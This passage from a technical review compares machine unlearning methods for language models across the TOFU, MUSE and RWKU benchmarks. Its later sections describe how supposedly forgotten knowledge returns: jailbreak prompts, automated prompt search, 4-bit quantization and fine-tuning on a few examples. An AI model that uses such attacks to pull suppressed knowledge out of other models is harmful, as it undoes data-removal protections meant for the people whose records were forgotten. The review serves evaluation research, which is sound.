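| Retrained model | 0.246 | 0.282 | 0.089 |
| NPO | 0.165 | 0.310 | 0.128 |
| ULD | 0.249 | 0.315 | 0.050 |
| EASE | 0.259 | 0.245 | 0.047 |

The paper's goal is to match the retrained model, whose leakage is 0.282, and ULD and EASE miss it by about the same amount. ULD's leakage is 0.315, which is 0.033 too high, and EASE's is 0.245, which is 0.037 too low. The paper nevertheless presents this drop as a 22% improvement over ULD. It is clearer that both methods preserved the answer about the retained author, while NPO damaged it.

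Another comparison better supports EASE's resemblance to retraining. On the 5% task, the KL divergence between each method's distribution of truth ratios and the retrained model's was 0.016 for EASE, 0.050 for ULD and 0.268 for SimNPO, although the confidence intervals for EASE and ULD overlap.

EASE depends heavily on choosing the right nearby examples. With Llama-2-7B on the 5% task, the experimenters compared three ways of selecting 40 retained examples and kept everything else the same:

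| Selected examples | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE, forgotten authors | ROUGE, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the forget set | 0.92 | 0.63 | 36.1 | 79.2 |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Least similar | 0.11 | 0.14 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Choosing the retained examples at random ruined the model, even though the method and the number of examples were the same. The extent of the damage is surprising because the random examples were also answers about fictitious authors, written in the same style. The strength settings may have suited only the similar examples, and tuning them separately for the random ones might have preserved some utility. Either way, a developer who misjudges which retained facts are close to the forget set could make a mild method destructive. Even with the best selection, the ROUGE score on retained authors was 79, compared with about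 98 for the original model.

### What one can guarantee

All these methods leave the choice of strength to trial and error. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* derives a safe limit on that strength. Its formula is the same as the one for two assistants, which the paper treats as "proxies", rough models of the data with and without the forget set.

Let $p_r$ be the true distribution of the retained data, which an ideal retrained model would reproduce. With $D$ for KL divergence averaged over inputs, the unlearned model's error is

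$$D(p_r \,\|\, p_{\text{unlearned}}) = D(p_r \,\|\, p_{\text{original}}) + Z(\alpha) + \alpha\left[D(p_r \,\|\, p_{\text{clean}}) - D(p_r \,\|\, p_{\text{exposed}})\right]$$

The first term is the error before unlearning. The bracket is negative or zero if the clean assistant models the retained data at least as well as the exposed one does, and this is the paper's main assumption. $Z(\alpha)$ is the average logarithm of the sum that rescales the probabilities to 1:

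$$Z(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sum_v p_{\text{original}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{clean}}(v)}{p_{\text{exposed}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

It is zero at α = 0 and its graph curves upwards. If it falls at first, it must later climb back to zero, and the α where it reaches zero again is the safe limit. Up to that limit, unlearning cannot increase the average error if the assumption holds. A developer can find the limit with a simple numerical search and doesn't need the retrained model.

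For the Newton prompt alone, the limit on α is about 1.32. Setting α to this limit lowers the KL divergence from 0.94 to 0.02. The exact answer, α = 1.5, lies beyond the limit, so a setting outside the safe range is not necessarily wrong.

The main assumption failed in some of the paper's experiments when the proxies were poor. The procedure therefore first tests the assumption on held-out retained data. If the test fails, the procedure sets α to zero, which leaves the model unchanged. The test covers only the part of the assumption about retained data.

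A second bound, which does not need the main assumption, depends on the difference between two modelling errors: the clean assistant's on the retained data and the exposed assistant's on all the data. Two equally inaccurate assistants can therefore still give a good correction. This favours building both the same way, as Divergence Decoding did on TOFU. ULD's implicit second assistant always gives a uniform distribution, so its errors are unlikely to match those of the first.

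The paper applies its results to ULD and UCD in theory, but its experiments used only image classifiers. In one, a classifier that separated vehicles from animals had to forget its airplane pictures. The average divergence from the retrained classifier on test images fell from 0.49 to 0.06 with the best proxies, compared with 0.27 for the closest gradient method. Two independently retrained classifiers differed by about 0.001, so even the best proxies left a large gap.

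The guarantee averages over inputs drawn from the data, but a language model continues from its own output, which may become unlike anything in the data. This experiment could not show that difficulty. The model may also move closer to the retrained one on average while still revealing a particular person's records, and the paper states that its bounds are not privacy guarantees for single examples.

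## The same benchmark for both kinds of method

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that introduce a new method, where its developers also choose the settings of its competitors. Shared benchmarks limit that freedom by fixing the model, the forget set and the scores. Their rankings still differ, largely because the methods run at different strengths and the benchmarks combine scores in different ways.

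### Eight methods on news and novels

On MUSE, Lee and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO alone, with ordinary training on retained text, and with a KL term that keeps the model's predictions on that text close to the original ones. The other two methods use a reinforced model, which is the original model trained for ten more epochs on the forget set. The task-vector method subtracts the weight change caused by that extra training from the original weights. A version of Who's Harry Potter uses the reinforced model to adjust the original model's probabilities during generation.

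| Method | News: verbatim | News: knowledge | News: utility | News: privacy | Books: verbatim | Books: knowledge | Books: utility | Books: privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −25.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | +108.1 | 0 | 0 | 10.7 | −26.5 |
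| Gradient ascent, KL term | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 | −40.2 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | +24.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −24.3 |
| NPO, retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | +105.8 | 0 | 0 | 22.8 | −30.8 |
| NPO, KL term | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 | −43.5 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | −99.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 | −57.5 |
| Who's Harry Potter, test version | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | +109.6 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 | +56.5 |

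Without a retain term, gradient ascent and NPO reduced both memorization and utility to zero on both corpora. When a retain term was added, its type mattered more on News than the choice between the two methods. Training on the retain data gave privacy scores above +100, which means severe over-forgetting, while the KL term gave scores near −96, almost the same as before unlearning.

A single model can also forget too much by one measure and too little by another. NPO with retain training cut verbatim memorization of the news articles to 1.2, far below the retrained model's 20.8. But it left the knowledge score at 54.6, above the retrained model's 33.1.

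Plain gradient ascent had the privacy score closest to zero on News, although the resulting model was useless. A collapsed model probably assigns equally low likelihood to forgotten and unseen articles, so a membership inference attack cannot distinguish them. A good privacy score is therefore weak evidence of successful unlearning unless the model's utility is also reported.

Task vectors had almost no effect. The introduction to the MUSE preprint calls them "especially effective" at removing memorization, but its own results contradict this. Its appendix lists a strength of 512 for them on both corpora. Multiplying the weight change by 512 would normally break the model, so either the change was tiny or the number meant something else. Huang and colleagues did use task vectors to make a model forget on TOFU, and *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026)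 calls such methods "currently underexplored", so the failure here may be due more to the setup than to the method.

Lee and colleagues also enlarged the News forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. Utility after gradient ascent and NPO, with or without retain terms, fell as the set grew. It also tended to fall when the same amount of text arrived as four separate requests.

### A shortened Who's Harry Potter

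The version of Who's Harry Potter in this test omits the dictionary of generic terms and the final fine-tuning. It computes new probabilities for each token as the model writes:

$$p_{\text{unlearned}} = p_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(p_{\text{reinforced}} - p_{\text{original}})$$

This makes it closer to logit subtraction than to Eldan and Russinovich's published method, although it subtracts probabilities instead of logits. It also lacks their ReLU, so it raises the probability of any token that the extra training made less likely.

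The strength α was 4 on News and 256 on Books. The difference may come from how well the original model had memorized the text. Suppose the original model gives the next word of a news article a probability of 0.90 and the reinforced model gives it 0.98. With α = 4, the new probability is 0.58. For a novel that the original model can reproduce, the two probabilities might be 0.997 and 0.999. Setting α to 4 then lowers the probability only to 0.989, while setting it to 256 lowers it to about 0.49.

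On News, utility fell from 55.2 to 28.3, and the model's knowledge score on the forgotten articles fell below the retrained model's. On Books, utility fell only from 66.9 to 63.6 and the model mostly stopped reciting the novels, but its knowledge score fell only from 59.4 to 55.7. So the method was aggressive on News and, except for recitation, conservative on Books.

The retain sets may explain part of this contrast. On News, the forgotten and retained texts are all BBC articles, so a reinforced model learns their shared style, and subtracting its effect damages both. The retained text for Books is a fan encyclopedia, which is written very differently from the novels. Knowledge of the novels may have remained because further training to predict their sentences hardly changes how a model answers questions about them, which leaves little to subtract.

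By the preprint's own definition, a large positive privacy score means over-forgetting, but the preprint labels the News score of +109.6 as under-forgetting. Every other positive score in the same table is labeled over-forgetting. Since the retrained model's AUC on News was 0.47, the score corresponds to an AUC of about 0.99. An attacker could pick out the forgotten articles almost perfectly because the model assigned them abnormally low probability.

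None of this says much about the full recipe, in which the dictionary did most of the work.

### Stopping rules

Lee and colleagues checked each model after every epoch and stopped training once its utility fell below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs if it never did. They used the same criterion to choose α for the two methods that use it.

This rule checked gradient ascent too rarely. Each training step covered about 65,000 tokens, so an epoch on the News forget set took only about 12 steps, and utility was already zero by the first check. Checking after every step might have found a model that had forgotten something and still worked, though earlier experiments suggest that this stage is short.

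The rule also makes little sense on Books, where the original model's utility (66.9) is already below the retrained model's (74.5). Taken literally, the rule would stop every method at the first check, but the listed runs with a KL term lasted four and five epochs.

A later test on News shows how much such choices matter. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, the paper that introduced EASE, reports nearly the same scores for the original and retrained models as Lee and colleagues do. But gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with retain training, has a utility of 46.0 instead of 27.3 and a verbatim memorization score of 32.5 instead of 4.9. The method listed as NPO has a utility of 46.5 and presumably includes a retain term, since NPO alone collapsed in the earlier test. Task vectors, which left the model almost unchanged in the earlier test, raised verbatim memorization to 77.4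 and lowered utility to 47.9 in this one.

### OpenUnlearning's ranking and its reverse

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU's 10% task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They included gradient methods; methods that train the model towards refusals or plausible wrong answers; UNDIAL, which trains it towards adjusted distributions; and RMU, which pushes its internal representations of the text to be forgotten in a random direction. None of the eight subtracts logits at test time.

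Merchant and Levy later used the same kind of scores. The privacy score, which is based on four membership inference attacks, penalizes a model for going below the retrained model, but the forgetting score does not. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of answers to forgotten questions. The main ranking uses the harmonic mean of all three scores, and an alternative ranking leaves out privacy.

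| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Refusals, ordinary training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Refusals, preference training | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
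| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Leaving out privacy moves gradient difference from last place to first. This ranking is misleading because it penalizes the retrained model, which represents perfect unlearning. That model scores 0.31 on forgetting and 0.99 on utility, so its harmonic mean is 0.47, although the paper repeats the 0.58 from the main ranking. Six of the eight methods would therefore score higher than the retrained model, mostly because they forget more.

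Dorna and colleagues allowed each method 27 tuning trials and listed between 20 and 27 settings for each. They chose among these by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, leaving out privacy because a real developer has no retrained model to compute it with. This is reasonable, but it favours settings that forget too much, and the main ranking then penalizes those settings. SimNPO may have come first partly because none of its settings pushed forgetting far beyond the level of the retrained model.

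Tuning also affects how conservative a method looks. UNDIAL has a fixed target and preserved more of GPT-Neo's writing quality than NPO did in the strong settings that Dong and colleagues tested. In this benchmark, UNDIAL caused about half as much forgetting as NPO but reduced utility more. NPO's overall score also varies. It is 0.15 in this benchmark but 0.67 in Merchant and Levy's test, which used the same task and similar metrics but a larger model and different settings.

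### Testing the measures

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve of the measures on models that had the forget-set knowledge and models that did not. Some of the models with the knowledge had learned it from paraphrased answers and some from biographies. Those without it had trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of celebrities. A measure that only detected the style of TOFU's answers would therefore confuse the two groups.

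Extraction strength had the best results overall. It is one minus the smallest share of an answer that someone must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If the model needs the first four tokens of a ten-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.6. It separated the two groups with a score of 0.92 out of 1, compared with only 0.71 for the probability of a paraphrased answer. The truth ratio separated them slightly better, but extraction strength did better overall because it also remained reliable when the experimenters retrained or compressed the models.

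However, it cannot detect over-forgetting on its own. A model that writes gibberish has an extraction strength near zero, which looks like excellent unlearning.

### ULD against NPO, on two models

The largest comparison to include logit subtraction is in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026). It covers 13 methods on TOFU with Llama-2-7B and 12 of them with Llama-3.1-8B. This selection gives the paper's overall scores:

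| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1% | 5% | 10% | Llama-3.1-8B, 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Preference training towards refusals | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| SimNPO | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
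| BS-S | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| ULD | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| EASE | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

On Llama-2-7B, ULD beats NPO on every task, and its lead grows as the forget set gets larger. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two are almost level on the 5% task, and NPO wins the 10% task with 0.63 to ULD's 0.55. SimNPO is also well ahead of NPO on the larger tasks with Llama-2-7B but far behind it with Llama-3.1-8B.

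Part of this reversal probably comes from the version of NPO used. On Llama-2-7B, all nine forget-quality scores for gradient ascent, NPO and ULD match those that Ji and colleagues published, to the precision given. Their NPO scores are for NPO without a retain term, which kept little model utility on the larger tasks. NPO kept far more utility on Llama-3.1-8B, so that version probably had a retain term. If so, the table compares ULD with a different version of NPO on each model.

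The details of the 10% task on Llama-3.1-8B are more informative than the overall scores:

| Method | Forgetting | Forget quality | Utility with fluency | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| ULD | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| EASE | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

ULD has clearly higher model utility than NPO, but NPO is slightly ahead on the broader utility score, which in OpenUnlearning also counts fluency on forgotten questions. The overall scores match the harmonic mean of forgetting and this broader score, so model utility affects them only as part of the broader score, and forget quality and privacy don't affect them at all.

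ULD lost mainly because it forgot less than the retrained model. Either its subtraction weight was too low for this task, or its assistant had learned the forget set too weakly. Raising the weight might have reversed the result, perhaps with some loss of utility. NPO also forgot less than the retrained model on the 1% task (0.31 compared with 0.53). It may have forgotten more on the 10% task because, with a fixed number of epochs, a larger forget set means more training steps.

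### Refusals and the choice of retain term

Preference training towards refusals, which ruined the model in Ji and colleagues' TOFU test, also scores 0 overall here on the 10% task with Llama-2-7B. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse on the same model in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, the method kept a utility of about 76 out of 100, almost the same as before unlearning. On the 5% and 10% tasks, utility was exactly 0 with either ordinary retain training or a KL term. NPO kept a utility of about 57 on both tasks.

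Changing the retain term prevented the collapse. On the 5% task, ordinary training on written refusals left the model with a utility of 0 with either of the usual retain terms, but 75 with a third one. The model forgot somewhat less with the third term, with a forgetting score of 61 instead of 70.

Zare Zade and colleagues' own method also trains the model towards a substitute. They flatten the original model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, and use the result as a teacher. In their tests, this teacher was much worse than the original model at predicting facts, but its predictions of words such as "is" and "the" worsened less. On the 5% task, the student model scored 74 for utility and 78 for forgetting. Methods that supply a substitute therefore produced some of the best and some of the worst results in this comparison.

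### Matching the strength settings

If one method forgets more and another retains more, a table of single results cannot show which is better. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, solve this by adjusting every model until all have lost about the same amount of retained knowledge. They mix the weights from before and after unlearning:

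$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

An α of 0 gives the original model, and an α of 1 gives the fully unlearned one. For each method, they find the largest α that preserves a chosen share of the original extraction strength on retained data. They then compare how much of the forget set each mixed model can still reproduce.

Suppose one method lowers the forget-set score from 0.80 to 0 but also cuts the retained score from 0.80 to 0.20. A second method lowers the forget-set score to 0.30 and the retained score to 0.76. If mixing raises the first method's retained score to 0.76 and its forget-set score to 0.50, the second method is better at that retained score because its forget-set score is lower.

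After this adjustment, extraction strength on the forget set for Llama-2-7B was as follows, where lower is better:

| Method | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Training towards refusals | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
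| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Gradient difference, which came last in OpenUnlearning's main ranking, has the lowest score on two of the three tasks. Before the adjustment, plain gradient ascent erased nearly everything, including the retained data, while NPO removed too little. Training towards refusals removed little on the 10% task. If someone supplies the start of an old answer, a model that has only learned to begin with "I don't know" may still complete it.

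The adjustment was not exact, as retained scores in this table range from about 0.70 to 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the original model. Small differences between methods therefore mean little. The ranking of the methods also changes with the wording of the answers. On paraphrased answers in the 10% task, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a KL term and NPO all scored about 0.12.

Wang and colleagues argue that mixing works better than tuning for this purpose because a model's behaviour changes smoothly with α but often abruptly with a learning rate. Mixing also requires no new training. They still tuned each method first, choosing retain weights of 2 for gradient difference, 10 for the KL version and 20 for NPO. Ji and colleagues had used a weight of 1 for every method they compared with ULD, which may have disadvantaged NPO in particular.

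The same adjustment is even simpler for logit subtraction. Mixing the original logits with those after subtraction gives

$$(1-a)\,l_{\text{original}} + a\,(l_{\text{original}} - \alpha\, l_{\text{assistant}}) = l_{\text{original}} - a\alpha\, l_{\text{assistant}}$$

This is the same as lowering the subtraction weight from $\alpha$ to $a\alpha$. A tester could therefore compare ULD with gradient methods at equal retained knowledge without retraining anything.

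Dorna and colleagues object that this procedure relies on extraction strength alone, which does not measure privacy or whether answers to forgotten questions remain fluent. Matching methods on retained knowledge also compares them at only one level of damage, and they may rank differently at another.

### Drawing the frontier

For a fuller comparison, an evaluator can run every method at many strengths and plot forgetting against utility. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The frontier consists of the results that no other result dominates. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better however much forgetting the developer needs, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on that amount.

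In the MUSE results on News, the choice of axes changes which methods are on the frontier. If one axis is verbatim memorization, NPO with retain training dominates the shortened Who's Harry Potter, with a lower verbatim score (1.2 against 19.7) and higher utility (40.5 against 28.3). If that axis is knowledge memorization instead, Who's Harry Potter is on the frontier and NPO with retain training is not. If the goal is to match the retrained model, the axis should measure distance from that model, because otherwise plain gradient ascent would be at one end of the frontier with a score of zero.

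*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a frontier to evaluate KARU, a reinforcement-learning method that penalizes words carrying the forgotten facts and rewards refusals. Xu, Qu and colleagues tested KARU with Llama-3-8B on RWKU, the benchmark for forgetting famous people. A lower forget score and a higher score on neighbouring knowledge are better. RULE is an earlier reinforcement-learning method that rewards or penalizes whole answers, and PPO and GRPO are the training algorithms.

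| Method | Forget score | Neighbouring knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| Refusal training | 58.7 | 77.9 | 63.6 |
| SimNPO | 44.7 | 77.0 | 62.7 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| RULE, PPO | 30.3 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| KARU, PPO | 23.7 | 67.7 | 63.5 |
| KARU, GRPO | 22.6 | 71.1 | 63.0 |

Gradient ascent is the most conservative method here. At the setting used, it removed less knowledge than refusal training did and kept slightly more neighbouring knowledge. KARU with GRPO dominates RULE and the other version of KARU in these rows, but not gradient ascent, refusal training, SimNPO or NPO, which all kept more neighbouring knowledge.

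Xu and colleagues draw a whole curve for each method from checkpoints saved during training, then measure the area under it. KARU's area was 78.7% larger than RULE's, but that percentage depends on how they scaled the plot, so the positions of the curves are better evidence. They cut the curves to a shared range and stretched it to run from 0 to 1. If the range for retained knowledge were 65 to 75, scores of 70 and 72 would become 0.5 and 0.7, and a two-point difference would look like a 40% improvement.

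### Damage close to the forget set

In the same table, MMLU scores stay between 62.7 and 63.6 across all the methods and variants that Xu and colleagues tested, while scores for neighbouring knowledge range from 61.4 to 81.4. A comparison that used only MMLU would therefore miss large differences in how much the methods damage neighbouring knowledge.

Xu and colleagues measured how close each retained example is to the forget set in the model's internal representations. The closer an example was, the less of its original answer the model kept, as measured by ROUGE. They also cite theoretical work from 2026 by Dolgova and Stich, which links this damage to the similarity between retained and forgotten examples. This agrees with the results for ULD and EASE on TOFU, where accuracy on the retained authors fell even when overall utility barely changed.

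KARU therefore trains more often on the closest retained examples. It ranks them by distance from the forget set and gives each one a sampling weight of

$$w = 1 + \beta\,\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of examples that count as close. With β = 2 and $K$ = 100, the closest example gets a weight of almost 3, the fiftieth gets 2, and everything from the hundredth onwards gets 1. The distances changed by only about 1% on average during training, so one calculation at the start was enough.

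With the other parts of the method in place, this sampling raised the score for neighbouring knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 under PPO and from 65.3 to 71.1 under GRPO. The forget score changed by half a point or less. The sampling therefore avoided some of the damage that usually accompanies stronger forgetting, without making the method weaker.

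## Whether the forgotten knowledge comes back

Benchmarks test a model as its developer leaves it, but knowledge that seemed to be gone can return when users ask different kinds of questions, compress the model to run on a smaller computer or train it further. Ren and colleagues therefore sort unlearning methods by aim into removal, which tries to erase knowledge from the weights, and suppression, which only keeps it out of the answers. They class gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors as attempts at removal, and refusals, wrong answers and logit subtraction as suppression.

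An unlearning method may hide knowledge instead of removing it. Ren and colleagues found no theoretical guarantee that gradient ascent removes knowledge, and they cite growing evidence that it often only suppresses it. Models that had unlearned TOFU's fictitious authors could still answer some questions when the form of the question changed slightly, and further training could restore the knowledge even when the new text did not contain it. They also argue that suppression may be enough to block harmful answers, but that data protection law may require removal.

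### Eight tests of the released Harry Potter model

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested Eldan and Russinovich's published Harry Potter model in eight ways. Only one of the 17 earlier papers they surveyed had tested an unlearned model by fine-tuning it, and none had used other languages or jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions).

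| Test | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Still less familiar with the books than the original model |
| Jailbreak prompts | Modest rise in familiarity |
| Some context about the books in the prompt | Rise in familiarity |
| Fine-tuning on excerpts | After 8,000 sentences, about 10% of the books, familiarity close to the original model's |
| Trivia questions | Better than the original on short answers, slightly worse on two-way choices |
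| Answers read from internal activations | As accurate as the original on easy questions |
| Comparison with telling the original model to act ignorant | Lower familiarity than the instructed original |
| Related subjects | Lower familiarity with English mythology and the making of the films |

In Eldan and Russinovich's test, GPT-4 scores completions for familiarity. Before any attack, Lynch and colleagues measured a score of 0.09 for the unlearned model, 77% below the original model's score. Eldan and Russinovich had reported 0.007, a 98% reduction. Differences in GPT-4's judgments may explain part of the gap between the two results.

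The unlearned model scored lower than the original on familiarity with the books in every comparison under the same conditions, so the training had an effect, but mainly on how the model continues a story. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the familiarity score is unusually favorable to this method, because a high score requires terms specific to the books, which the training taught the model to avoid. On trivia questions, which test the same knowledge through a different behavior, the unlearned model performed almost the same as the original.

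A model trained without the novels could still know some of the answers, but an unlearned model that does about as well as the original has probably forgotten very little of what these questions cover.

### Leakage under pressure

To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, used 250 prompts to measure how often unlearned models revealed something specific to the books. They repeated the test after an automated search for prompts that expose hidden knowledge. The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to a leak.

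| Model | Original, before search | Who's Harry Potter, before | Who's Harry Potter, after | Task vector, before | Task vector, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7 | 0 | 8.4 | about 0 | 4.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 84.9 |

The replacement-token method leaked less than task vectors on the two models that knew the books best. To and Le tested gradient ascent and NPO for other effects but give no leakage rates for them. Both methods ruined the models' ability to predict ordinary text. On Llama-2-7B, average accuracy on nine general tests fell from 58% to 39% with gradient ascent and 35% with NPO, so a low leakage rate would have meant little.

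With task vectors, Llama-3.1-8B leaked on 46% of the prompts before the search and 85% after it, although its forgetting score almost matched that of a model never trained on the books and its general accuracy hardly changed. On Llama-2-13B, the forgetting score and accuracy matched the original model's to four decimal places, which suggests that the method barely changed the model. On Llama-2-7B, the method raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 12 to 1,867.

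These rates lack a control, because the published figures do not include the same search on the original models or on a model that had never seen the books. After the search, some unlearned models leaked more often than the original model did without it, so the search may have led to some of the references. The high rates are good evidence that knowledge of Harry Potter survived, but they do not measure how much of it came from the novels.

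### How rounding can undo unlearning

Forgotten knowledge can come back without a deliberate attack. Developers often quantize a model, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can reverse much of the forgetting.

With $N$ bits, a simple form of quantization replaces a weight $w$ by the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

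$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. Real weights are much smaller, but only the proportions matter here.

1. With 4 bits, the step size is 200/8 = 25, so the available values include 0, 25 and 50.
2. A weight of 30 in the original model rounds to 25.
3. Unlearning lowers that weight to 27, which also rounds to 25. The change has disappeared.
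4. With 8 bits, the step size is 200/128, or about 1.56. The original weight rounds to 29.7 and the unlearned one to 26.6, so most of the change survives.

A change to a weight can survive rounding even if it is smaller than the step size, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues state. With a step size of 25, for example, a tiny increase can make a weight just below 37.5 round to 50 instead of 25. But if the weights are spread evenly, a change of 3 alters the rounded value of only about 12% of them.

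Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly because developers want to protect its other abilities. The highest learning rate in the MUSE benchmark was 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Retain terms also discourage large changes.

The results on the Books task of MUSE fit this explanation.

| Method | Verbatim, full precision | Verbatim, 8 bits | Verbatim, 4 bits | Utility, full precision | Utility, 4 bits |
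|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained model | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 17.8 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
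| NPO, KL term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed little, but rounding them to 4 bits restored most of the memorized text in three of the four models trained with a retain term. The 4-bit rounding also recovered some of the lost utility, because it brought the whole model closer to the rounded original. Two 4-bit methods more sophisticated than simple rounding gave similar results on the news articles.

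Zhang and colleagues report that methods with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. A simple average of their verbatim and knowledge scores for the news articles and the novels gives 23% and 86%. The 83% and 86% are relative to a rounded version of the original model, which had itself lost some knowledge. Relative to the original at full precision, the average after rounding is about 62%.

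By the same simple average, the retrained model scores 38% of the original at full precision and 50% after 4-bit rounding. The unlearned models score 23% and 86%, so they forget too much at full precision and far too little after rounding. A benchmark that tests only the full-precision model would not detect this change.

Larger weight changes survive rounding better but tend to do more damage. Zhang and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.00005 to 0.0002, updating only the parts of the model where the forgetting loss had the largest gradients. With gradient ascent and a KL term, verbatim memorization stayed at about 16 after 4-bit rounding instead of rising to 76, but utility after rounding fell from 51.3 to 35.5. With ordinary retain training in place of the KL term, the truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2. The results also depended strongly on the settings, so a larger learning rate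 alone is not a reliable fix.

### Relearning from twenty examples

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further. Yin and colleagues (July 2026) tested how well 14 unlearning methods withstood this on TOFU's 10% task. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 of the forgotten questions and answers, then measured its answers to other forgotten questions.

They explain the results with a quantity called the answer margin. For the correct next token $y$,

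$$m = \log p_y - \log \max_{v \neq y} p_v$$

The margin is the gap between the logit of the correct token and that of its strongest competitor. In the Newton example, the original logits of 5, 2 and 1 give "physicist" a margin of 3 over "musician", while the retrained model's logits of 2, 2 and 1 give it a margin of 0. An unlearned model with logits of 3, 2 and 1 has a margin of 1, so "physicist" is still the most likely answer. Yin and colleagues measure the margin at the position in each answer where the model is most uncertain, because the easy words would otherwise dominate the average.

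In 41 of the 42 cases (14 methods at three model sizes each), the average margin was above the retrained model's. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model that gradient difference had badly damaged. Models with a larger remaining gap tended to relearn more, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.91 depending on model size.

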